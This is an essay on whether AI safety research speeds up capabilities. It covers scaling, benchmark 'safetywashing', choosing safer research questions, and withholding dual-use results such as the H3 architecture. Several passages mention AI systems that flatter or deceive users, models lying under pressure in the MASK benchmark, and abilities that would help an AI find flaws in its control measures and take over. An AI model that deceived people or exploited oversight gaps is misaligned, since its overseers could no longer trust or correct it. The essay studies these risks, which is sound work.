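This history provides little evidence about B, which concerns side effects, but it shows that researchers who care about safety can still have a large effect on capabilities. Christiano believes that faster progress was good on balance until about GPT-3. He argued that if GPT-3 had existed in 2010, developers would have used up the easy improvements earlier and the world would have had longer to respond. Conjecture placed the turning point nearer GPT-2. It also doubted that large language models were inevitable, and thought that without GPT-2 and GPT-3 the field might have settled on a safer design, such as many small networks that each solve part of a problem.

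RLHF is harder to classify. OpenAI's alignment researchers used it to make language models follow instructions, and it later helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Critics regard RLHF as safety research that brought billions of dollars into AI. Christiano replied that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT attracted so much attention largely because OpenAI let anyone use it for free. Anthropic had already trained a very similar chatbot and used it for research without publicity. If he is right, the decision to release ChatGPT did more to speed up AI than the research did, but he helped develop RLHF, so he is not a neutral judge.

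*When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that advancing capabilities can be rational for someone who cares about safety if they believe one kind of AI is safer than the others. For example, suppose language models have a 60 percent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if they do and 50 percent if something else does. The total risk is then 32 percent. Raising the chance that language models come first to 66 percent lowers the total to 30.2 percent.

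The argument fails if language models are not safer. Another researcher may also do little to change which kind of AI comes first, since so many people already work on language models. The example leaves out the preparation time that everyone loses if superintelligence arrives sooner.

### Would labs make the same gains anyway?

In 2026, safety researchers argued about whether to make AI systems better at safety research. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny had suggested speeding up the development of skills alignment research needs, including judgement about messy conceptual questions, while advancing general capabilities as little as possible. Wei Dai wanted AI with better strategic judgement, which could help people arrange a pause in AI development.

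A critic on LessWrong called such plans a bad bet. AI systems do badly at alignment research and at capabilities research for similar reasons, including weak reasoning about questions with no checkable answer. A technique that fixed this weakness in philosophy might also help AI invent new architectures. The critic expected trustworthiness to be a bigger problem than skill, because some current systems flatter or deceive their users, and nobody should rely on safety research from such a system.

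A researcher who had worked on training models in decision theory replied that the gains in general capabilities would be largely redundant, because labs already work so hard on coding and AI research that outsiders can add little. Labs pay much less attention to philosophy, so a modest effort there could achieve a lot. The researcher compared this to teaching a model Ainu, an endangered language of Japan. One of its few speakers could greatly improve a model's Ainu without making the model better at mathematics.

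The data sets involved can be very specialized. Anthropic describes one, DTBench, with 407 handwritten multiple-choice questions about decisions in which a model must predict its own behaviour or deal with near-copies of itself. Training a model to answer these probably does little to improve its ability to design an optimizer.

The critic doubted that anyone could consistently believe that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve, that it overlaps with capabilities, and that labs have already made all the easy gains in capabilities. The respondent avoided the contradiction by denying most of the overlap. Capabilities researchers had told the respondent that training on one kind of task usually doesn't carry over very far at small scales. One exception is asking a model to think step by step, which began as a simple prompt and led to much better reasoning in many subjects.

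Christiano had made a similar argument about redundancy and put numbers on it. He guessed that 10 percent more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3 percent, because they would duplicate work and would not bring more compute. Safety researchers who never worried about side effects would add even less, since they are not trying to speed up progress.

The same reasoning makes some side effects more worrying. The researcher who defended the philosophy data sets worried most about abilities that would help an AI take over but that companies are not trying to train, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to control it. Since nobody else is working to improve these abilities, a safety researcher could easily improve them a lot.

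The argument that labs would make the same discoveries anyway is most convincing for things they already measure constantly, such as learning rates and batch sizes. It is less convincing for theory, where fewer people work and a useful idea can go unused for years, as the one behind Muon did. Even a strong financial incentive does not guarantee quick discovery. Conjecture argued that markets become efficient only when well-informed people work to make them so. For example, the mistaken scaling rule of 2020 survived for two years.

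### Scaling research as a brake

Labs could also use research on scaling to slow AI down. For example, they could agree on a limit to how well a model may predict text, and relax it only once they had adequate safeguards. One possible measure is perplexity, which follows directly from the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a loss of 3.2 has a perplexity of about 25, so its predictions are as uncertain as a random pick from 25 equally likely tokens.

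Developers can forecast this measure, which is an advantage. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs that used far less compute, so a lab could find out before a large run whether the model was likely to cross a limit. But the limits would have to be very precise. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a perplexity of about 7.4 for Gopher and 7.2 for a model like Chinchilla, a difference of 2.5 percent, yet Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Labs would also have to agree on the test text and on how to adjust for different tokenizers, since both affect the result.

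Perplexity would also be easy to game. For example, a lab could raise its model's perplexity by leaving out training text that resembles the test, and so stay within the limit with a model that was just as useful for other work.

A limit on perplexity could also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, since they could use it to keep improving their models after reaching the limit. Reinforcement learning largely explains why o3 was more capable than GPT-4o at about the same pre-training loss.

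An enforced limit would also change the value of a better training method. A lab at the limit could use a more efficient optimizer to train its next model for less money, but not to lower the perplexity. Labs below the limit would reach it sooner, and developers outside the agreement could use the method without restriction.

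## How can researchers choose questions that favour safety?

How much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities seems to depend more on the question they study than on their field. Several people have therefore proposed rules for choosing questions. The histories of muP, training instability and grokking give a rough test of whether these rules would have worked.

### Four rules

The best-known rule is to measure a method's effects on safety and on general capabilities, and to prefer methods that improve only safety. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside apply a version of this rule to whole research areas. For each area, they ask how much improving general capabilities would help solve the problem, and how much solving the problem would improve general capabilities. The answers can differ. For example, a model that understands the world better should also make better moral decisions, but research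 on moral decisions need not improve a model's understanding of the world.

Suppose that existing models score, on average, half a point higher on a safety test for each extra point on a capability test. A new training method raises the safety score by 6 points and the capability score by 4. The extra capability would explain 2 of the 6 points, so the method beats the trend by 4. A method that raised safety by 4 points and left capability unchanged would also beat the trend by 4, but the rule favours it because it has no capabilities externality.

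Another rule is to study what a model learns and how it generalizes rather than how fast its loss falls. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI developers to chemical engineers, who control a reaction's ingredients and conditions to get the product they want, but AI developers don't know the exact properties of their product in advance. Scaling laws predict the loss, but networks with the same loss can behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Research on those differences can succeed without lowering the loss, so it offers less to a developer who wants cheaper training. Hobbhahn left the comparison of Adam with SGD out of his programme for a similar reason.

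Researchers can also work with existing models instead of building larger ones to study. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend this for research on moral reasoning, which they think should use the knowledge models already have. A team that builds a record-sized model to study how it trains has advanced capabilities before the safety work begins. Saved copies of open models often make this unnecessary. The search for grokking in OLMoE, for example, used ten copies that the model's developers had already saved. However, some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models larger than any outside researchers can examine.

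The last rule is to prefer questions that labs have little commercial reason to pursue, because doing safety work that a lab would do anyway adds little. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 61 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It concludes that three areas might progress slowly without outside support: deliberately training misaligned models to study them, the safety of groups of AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues) examines 1,178 safety and reliability papers from companies and universities. It finds that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while problems that arise in use, such as bias, got less attention. Its data ends in March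 2025, so researchers should check whether a neglected area is still neglected.

This rule makes a researcher's safety work more valuable, but it does not ensure that the work will speed up capabilities only slightly, a point Soares made about unusual research.

### Does a safety benchmark measure safety?

Anyone who measures safety and capability together needs a safety measure that isn't just another measure of capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to check whether a measure meets this requirement. The title is the paper's term for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

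They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They then combined each model's 12 scores into one capabilities score, giving more weight to tests that did more to separate the models. This single number captured 71 percent of the variation in the scores. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

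ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues counted a correlation below 0.4 as low. The table shows some of their results, with all scores arranged so that higher means safer.

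| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
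| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, concludes that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models do not solve, such as sycophancy, because more capable models will probably improve on the strongly correlated benchmarks anyway.

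A small change in the metric can reverse the result. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, so the first part of its score, which measures calibration error, is 0. The second part is 0.24, for a total of 0.24. A model that is always 90 percent confident but right only 80 percent of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score, 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on a language test, while a measure based only on calibration error had a correlation of 0.20.

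*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same idea to honesty. It asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then put them in situations that rewarded a false answer. An answer counted as a lie if it clearly contradicted the model's belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accurate beliefs but at −0.60 with honesty. A benchmark that scored only correct answers would have made the larger models look more honest.

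### What the correlation can miss

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that these correlations describe past releases. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two can rise together without either causing the other. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, the negative correlation for weapons knowledge could turn positive. A researcher could also get a low correlation by choosing the right models. adamk, who co-wrote the post, agreed that the correlations don't show causes and might not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

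Later work shows how much the results depend on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Judge, a benchmark that tests how well models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. With nine models, the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. R-Judge's official score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU for the same 20 models. That score also has a basic flaw, because a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

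How a benchmark is scored can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In a subset that covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models similarly, even when their subjects differed. A safety benchmark might therefore correlate weakly with multiple-choice capability tests only because it is graded differently.

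They also found that scores on some safety benchmarks still correlate with capability. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. That score is often the only bias result companies report in recent commercial releases.

A more basic limitation is that the correlation shows whether more capable models also score better on safety, not whether safety research increases capabilities, which is what a capabilities externality is. To measure that, researchers have to train the same model with and without a new method and compare both its safety and capability scores. The correlation check only helps them choose a safety score for this experiment.

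### Would the rules have worked?

The table gives rough judgements of whether each rule would have warned researchers at the start that their work might speed up capabilities.

| Rule | muP as early theory | Instability | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure safety and capability | Nothing to measure | Warning | No warning |
| Study what a model learns | No warning | Warning | No warning |
| Work at existing scale | No warning | No warning | No warning |
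| Prefer questions labs neglect | Unclear | Warning | Unclear |
| Check the safety benchmark | No benchmark | No benchmark | No benchmark |

The rules would have missed muP, which is probably the theoretical result that developers have used most. It began as a study of feature learning in very wide networks. That study asked what a network learns, and it relied on mathematics and small experiments. There was no safety or capability score to compare. Ren and colleagues left out several areas of safety research, including transparency, because those areas had no well-established benchmarks, and early theory lacks them too.

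The warning signs were obvious by the time *Tensor Programs V* appeared. The paper aimed to reduce the compute needed for tuning, its experiments measured loss, and half of its authors also worked on GPT-4. But the underlying theory already existed by then. Researchers might have noticed the risk earlier by asking what an engineer could change if they knew the answer to the research question. Here, the engineer could change each layer's learning rate, which every developer has to choose. But the same test would have wrongly flagged grokking research as risky, because an engineer can also change weight decay.

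Most of the warnings would have applied to research on training instability, and correctly, since preventing failed runs saves labs money. But a researcher who avoided the subject for that reason would have given up its most relevant result for safety, the successful prediction that training would diverge in a model with 4.8 billion weights.

The rules would have allowed most research on grokking, and no lab is known to have trained a production language model faster because of it. They would have flagged methods that aim to shorten the delay before a network generalises, such as Grokfast, but so far that warning would have been wrong.

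The rule of working at existing scale would not have helped researchers spot the risk in any of the three cases. Labs value muP and small-scale studies of instability because small models can show how to train large ones. The rule is more useful for screening out projects like GPT-3, where building the larger model is itself the advance.

Three cases are too few to show how often the rules are right, and the judgements are easier in hindsight. But the cases suggest that a researcher should check again whenever a project moves from theory to experiments or from small models to larger ones.

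### Three questions turned towards safety

Research on data mixtures asks which mix lowers the loss fastest. A question closer to safety is which data change a model's honesty. Researchers could take one existing model, train copies of it on equal amounts of different data, and test each copy with MASK. These results are invented:

| Copy | Lies under pressure | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 70% |
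| After data set A | 30% | 70% |
| After data set B | 45% | 78% |

Data set A made the model more honest, while B only taught it more facts. The researchers should also report how often each copy answers honestly, because MASK does not count evasion as lying and a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. In the original results, none of the leading models shown gave clearly honest answers more than 46 percent of the time.

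Research chosen to favour safety can still help capabilities. A method that finds the training data responsible for dishonest answers could probably also find the data responsible for good code. Hendrycks and Woodside add that lie detection might reveal knowledge that a model has but does not normally show, which could help developers get better performance from it.

Researchers who study how to stop a training run from diverging could instead study how to stop later training from undoing a model's safety training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite evidence that further training can easily do this, and suggest that the internal structures behind aligned behaviour may be more fragile than those behind core abilities. Following the method that predicted divergence, researchers could train models of several sizes on harmless new data, look for an internal measurement that changes before the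 models stop refusing harmful requests, and use it to predict when a larger model will stop refusing them.

The choice of safety score also matters. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so the experiment should measure both kinds of refusal. Wang and colleagues note that AgentHarm, which gives AI agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so new training that made a model less competent could make it look safer.

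Answering this question would help capabilities more than answering the one about honesty, because a method that protects safety training could also protect useful skills. Companies want models that can learn a new task without forgetting old ones.

Researchers who study grokking often ask how to make a network generalize sooner. A safety researcher could ask which rule a network will learn when several rules fit the training data. For example, suppose researchers train an assistant only on conversations in which the user is right. "Say what is true" and "agree with the user" then fit the data equally well, and researchers can only tell which rule the assistant learned by testing it on conversations in which the user is mistaken. They could then add such conversations to the training data and measure how many it takes to change the assistant's behaviour.

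Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* proposes a related experiment: creating models with similar capabilities but different personas and comparing how they behave in new situations. Keeping capabilities similar makes it easier to attribute a difference in behaviour to the persona. The work still has moderate value for capabilities, because a developer who can stop a model from learning to flatter users may also be able to stop it from learning to take shortcuts in programming.

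Research on some questions about generalization is much more useful for improving capabilities. Anthropic also recommends studying weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect answers. In one experiment, GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. This research is meant to prepare for AI systems that people can't supervise reliably. But the method succeeds when the strong model does the task better than its supervisor, so labs could also use it to improve performance wherever good training answers are scarce.

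### The cost of avoiding a topic

The main objection to these rules is that avoiding whole topics may set safety back more than it helps. Christiano argued this, partly because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics. A strict ban on work that advances capabilities as a side effect would also exclude some of the most useful results. adamk and colleagues hope for training methods that make safety properties improve along with capabilities, so that ordinary progress would make models safer. Developers would have a commercial reason to adopt such methods.

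Researchers could move to safer topics that have room for more people. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend research on making models averse to gaining more power than they need. When they wrote, only a handful of people worked on this, and they thought early progress would be easy. Such research should also reduce general capabilities slightly, because it restricts what a model can do. A researcher who moved to this topic from a crowded one might do more for safety and cause less harm. But Hendrycks and Woodside rate the problem as only moderately tractable, and an expert on optimizers may have little to contribute.

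Researchers who switch to a safer question within their topic can keep using their skills, so they lose less than if they changed topics. Whether they should switch depends on how much safety progress they would give up. Suppose the original question would produce 10 units of safety progress and do harm equal to 1 unit, while the safer version would produce 8 units and do harm equal to 0.2. The original is better, with a net benefit of 9 units against 7.8. If the original did harm equal to 4 units, its net benefit would fall to 6 and the safer version would be better. The rules are therefore most useful when two questions are about equally valuable for safety, or when a researcher is unusually likely to find a large gain in efficiency.

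## When should results about training be withheld?

Even a well-chosen safety question can lead to a method that makes training cheaper. Suppose a team studies how further training undoes a model's safety training. It finds an internal measurement that gives early warning of this, and a learning-rate schedule that saves a tenth of the compute. The team has to decide what to publish, and it has options besides publishing everything or nothing.

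### Between a full paper and silence

The team could delay the paper. Under the assumptions used earlier for CompleteP, publishing a gain of that size three months later would delay a milestone by 1.5 to 4 days on average, provided nobody else finds the method in the meantime. But other safety researchers would also have to wait three months for the measurement.

It could also share the work only with people it trusts. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) suggests doing this with some dual-use alignment findings, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. A leak becomes much more likely as the group grows. If each member independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking a result in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 percent for a group of five and 64 percent for a group of fifty.

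The team could instead publish the measurement and withhold the schedule. Other researchers must still be able to check the measurement, so the team may have to repeat its main experiment with ordinary settings. OpenAI similarly published its formula for GPT-4's loss but not how it chose the learning rate.

Researchers can also choose how widely to share a result. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, describe a scale that runs from private documents to forum posts, preprints and conference papers. The audience grows at each step, and a smaller share of it cares about alignment. Authors have limited control over how far a result spreads, though, and nobody can take it back once it is online. Neel Nanda's work on grokking, for example, spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

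### The 2023 debate over interpretability

Safety researchers worked out many of these arguments in 2023 while discussing mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a trained network. Hobbhahn and Chan thought there was no general answer, and that the decision depends mainly on how much a result helps alignment compared with how much it could help capabilities. They would show risky work to a few trusted people first and publish other work widely. They considered a basic insight into how networks work much riskier than another example of a known kind of circuit, which they rated very low risk.

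They also expected a few results to have most of the impact, so five harmless publications are poor evidence that a sixth, more important one will be harmless. But they thought secrecy had serious drawbacks. It would be harder for researchers to build on each other's work and for newcomers to enter the field, and authors would get less criticism.

Nate Soares went further in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He wanted researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to such insights and that closing the field would slow its growth. But he expected a successful field to come across serious capability gains before it made AI safe, so he thought it would have to go private before it reached those gains. He admitted that this "sucks, and puts us in a bind." He preferred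 a network across organizations whose members share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

One commenter on Soares's post wanted to start building such a system immediately, with non-disclosure agreements and central lists of trusted people. Another thought Soares underestimated the harm from secrecy because he pictured interpretability as a search for one big insight. If progress comes from software tools that thousands of people use and improve, secrecy excludes most of the people who would improve them. This commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

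Other researchers rejected general caution about publishing. One argued by analogy that a nuclear physicist who sees that a particular result could lead to a bomb has a reason to withhold it, but that withholding physics in general because it might somehow help build a bomb would achieve almost nothing. The same researcher argued that publishing should improve the balance between interpretability and capabilities, because so few people work on the first and so many on the second. A critic drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, arguing that the larger group will probably be the first to exploit a finding that is useful for both.

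The result also depends on how much each group gains from a typical finding, so the numbers alone aren't enough to decide this. One contributor to the debate thought the two gains rise together, since anyone who understands a network well enough to align it can also improve it. People might then not learn which use mattered more until years later, so Hobbhahn and Chan's test is hard to apply in advance.

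Nanda thought that choosing what to research mattered more than choosing what to publish. He reasoned that if publishing a result would do harm, the researchers could probably have worked on something better. He also told newcomers not to worry, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to advance capabilities by accident.

### The case of the hungry hippos

The debate had one concrete example, a language-model design called H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos). The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while H3's grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of tokens. Going from 1,000 tokens to 8,000 multiplies attention's compute by 64 and H3's by about 10.

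H3 is a state space model, a type of network that processes a text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Such models had done poorly on language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested them on two puzzles in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). The puzzles were inspired by Anthropic's research on induction heads. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In one puzzle, the model is given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer "2".

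The older models' mistakes suggested that they could not reliably remember what had followed a particular token or compare tokens across the text. Fu and colleagues designed a layer that does both. In its simplest form it is

output = Q × store(shift(K) × V)

where Q, K and V are numbers calculated from each token, as in attention. The shift step delays K by one token, so information about "a" is still available when "2" arrives. Multiplying it by V lets the "2" through, and the store step keeps it. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q brings the "2" back out.

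| Test | S4D (older) | Gated State Spaces (older) | H3 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction puzzle, accuracy | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall puzzle, accuracy | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the transformer. The largest hybrid had 2.7 billion weights.

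Some safety researchers thought H3 confirmed a theoretical worry, because work meant to make AI understandable had helped someone design a more capable model. Chan thought it showed little, because he knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and because most attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping as networks grow. He added that each case provides little evidence because so few advances last, but that a single one that did last could matter a lot. Even the person who presented H3 as a warning thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art.

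### What became of H3

That forecast now looks too confident. *Hyena Hierarchy*, which introduced H3's first successor, also used test tasks based on interpretability research and cited the original grokking paper. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) called H3 the basis of the best-known state space architectures and built their own block partly from H3's. Their main change made what the model remembers depend on the current token. On a task that requires copying some tokens and ignoring others, this change raised H3's accuracy from 57.0 to 99.7 percent. The largest Mamba model averaged 63.3 percent on common language tests, compared with 58.0 for an H3 hybrid of similar size.

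NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights that combines Mamba layers with attention, much as the H3 hybrid combined H3 layers with attention. Training it on 20 trillion tokens took about 1,000 times as much compute as training the largest H3 model.

H3 has a weaker link to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) names Kimi Delta Attention as one of the model's two main architectural changes. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it as a finer-grained version of Gated DeltaNet, a design that corrects its stored memory instead of only adding to it. An earlier paper, *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024), adds a short convolution to DeltaNet, which mixes each token with the few before it. The paper notes that this convolution generalizes H3's shift step. Kimi Delta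 Attention also uses short convolutions, according to hfviewer (2026), a site that tracks model designs. But Gu and Dao call H3's shift step a standard local convolution, so later designers could easily have included one without H3.

H3 is therefore a more serious warning than it seemed in 2023, because at least one large production model uses a design derived from it. It is much less clear how much of this depended on interpretability. Anthropic's research helped Fu and colleagues see what state space models lacked, but the parts of the H3 layer came from earlier work on state space models and linear attention, and the recall puzzle dates from 2016. The same group might have found the weakness in another way a few months later.

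H3 may not be the only case. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that close study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements, for instance through work on attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. However, the paper counts informal analysis as interpretability, and much of that analysis would have happened without a safety motive.

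### Why training methods are harder to keep secret

It took three and a half years and a major redesign to get from H3 to Nemotron 3 Ultra. A learning-rate rule can spread much faster. muP's rule for hidden layers can be stated in one sentence, and a lab can test it on small models before committing to a large run, so everyone who trains models can use it soon after it is published.

A leak spreads a training result nearly as well as a paper does, because there is so little to pass on. People also change jobs. Two researchers who worked on *Tensor Programs V* later helped found xAI, and they almost certainly still knew how to use muP. If a team announces that it has found a large saving but won't explain it, competitors still learn that the saving exists. A lab with plenty of compute can then look for it by fitting a formula to its own small training runs.

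Secrecy is therefore least effective against the largest labs. OpenAI helped develop muP and would have known it even if it had never been published, but Cerebras and TII would have had to find another method. So would safety researchers outside the labs, who need reliable settings to train models of several sizes and compare how they behave. These researchers also depend on what developers release, such as the saved copies of OLMoE and the record of K2-Horizon's failures.

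The decision to withhold a result can depend on whether labs already have it. Suppose publishing a paper would advance safety research by five days and capabilities by one day. With Christiano's value of 10 for C, the harm is ten units and the benefit five, so the authors should withhold the paper. But if there is an 80 percent chance that the leading labs already have an equivalent method, and publishing does no harm if they do, the expected harm falls to two units and the authors should publish. Authors often can't find out whether a lab has a method, because asking may give it away.

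The case for secrecy is stronger when a result comes from an unusual idea that few people would have reached. One commenter on Soares's post raised another reason for caution: trial and error gets more expensive as models do, so developers may start turning to research on how networks work for ideas they once found by tinkering.

### What large developers already publish

Some large developers publish far more about training than a safety group could withhold. NVIDIA (2025) promised to release the Nemotron 3 models' weights, training software and recipes, along with all the data it had the right to redistribute. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that the company published the weights, training data, recipes and reinforcement learning environments for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

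Moonshot did not disclose K3's training data and methods at launch, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It later published a 47-page technical report on the model's architecture, data and training, which *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes, and released code for the new attention method. Moonshot estimated that architectural changes and better recipes together made training K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. At the trend used earlier, that is a full year of progress in efficiency, and competitors can now read about much of the work behind it.

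Companies with closed models protect an advantage over competitors by not publishing their training results, but this also makes it harder for outside researchers to judge whether a new finding is already known.

The team with the early-warning measurement should probably publish it with ordinary settings and leave out the schedule. Safety researchers would lose almost nothing, and the schedule is worth at most about six weeks of efficiency progress, even if no lab has it. If the measurement worked only with the new schedule, the team would have a good case for publishing both, because labs tune their schedules constantly and may well have found something similar. If the schedule halved the compute and came from a new theory, the team should show it to a few trusted people before publishing, including someone who gains nothing from its publication.
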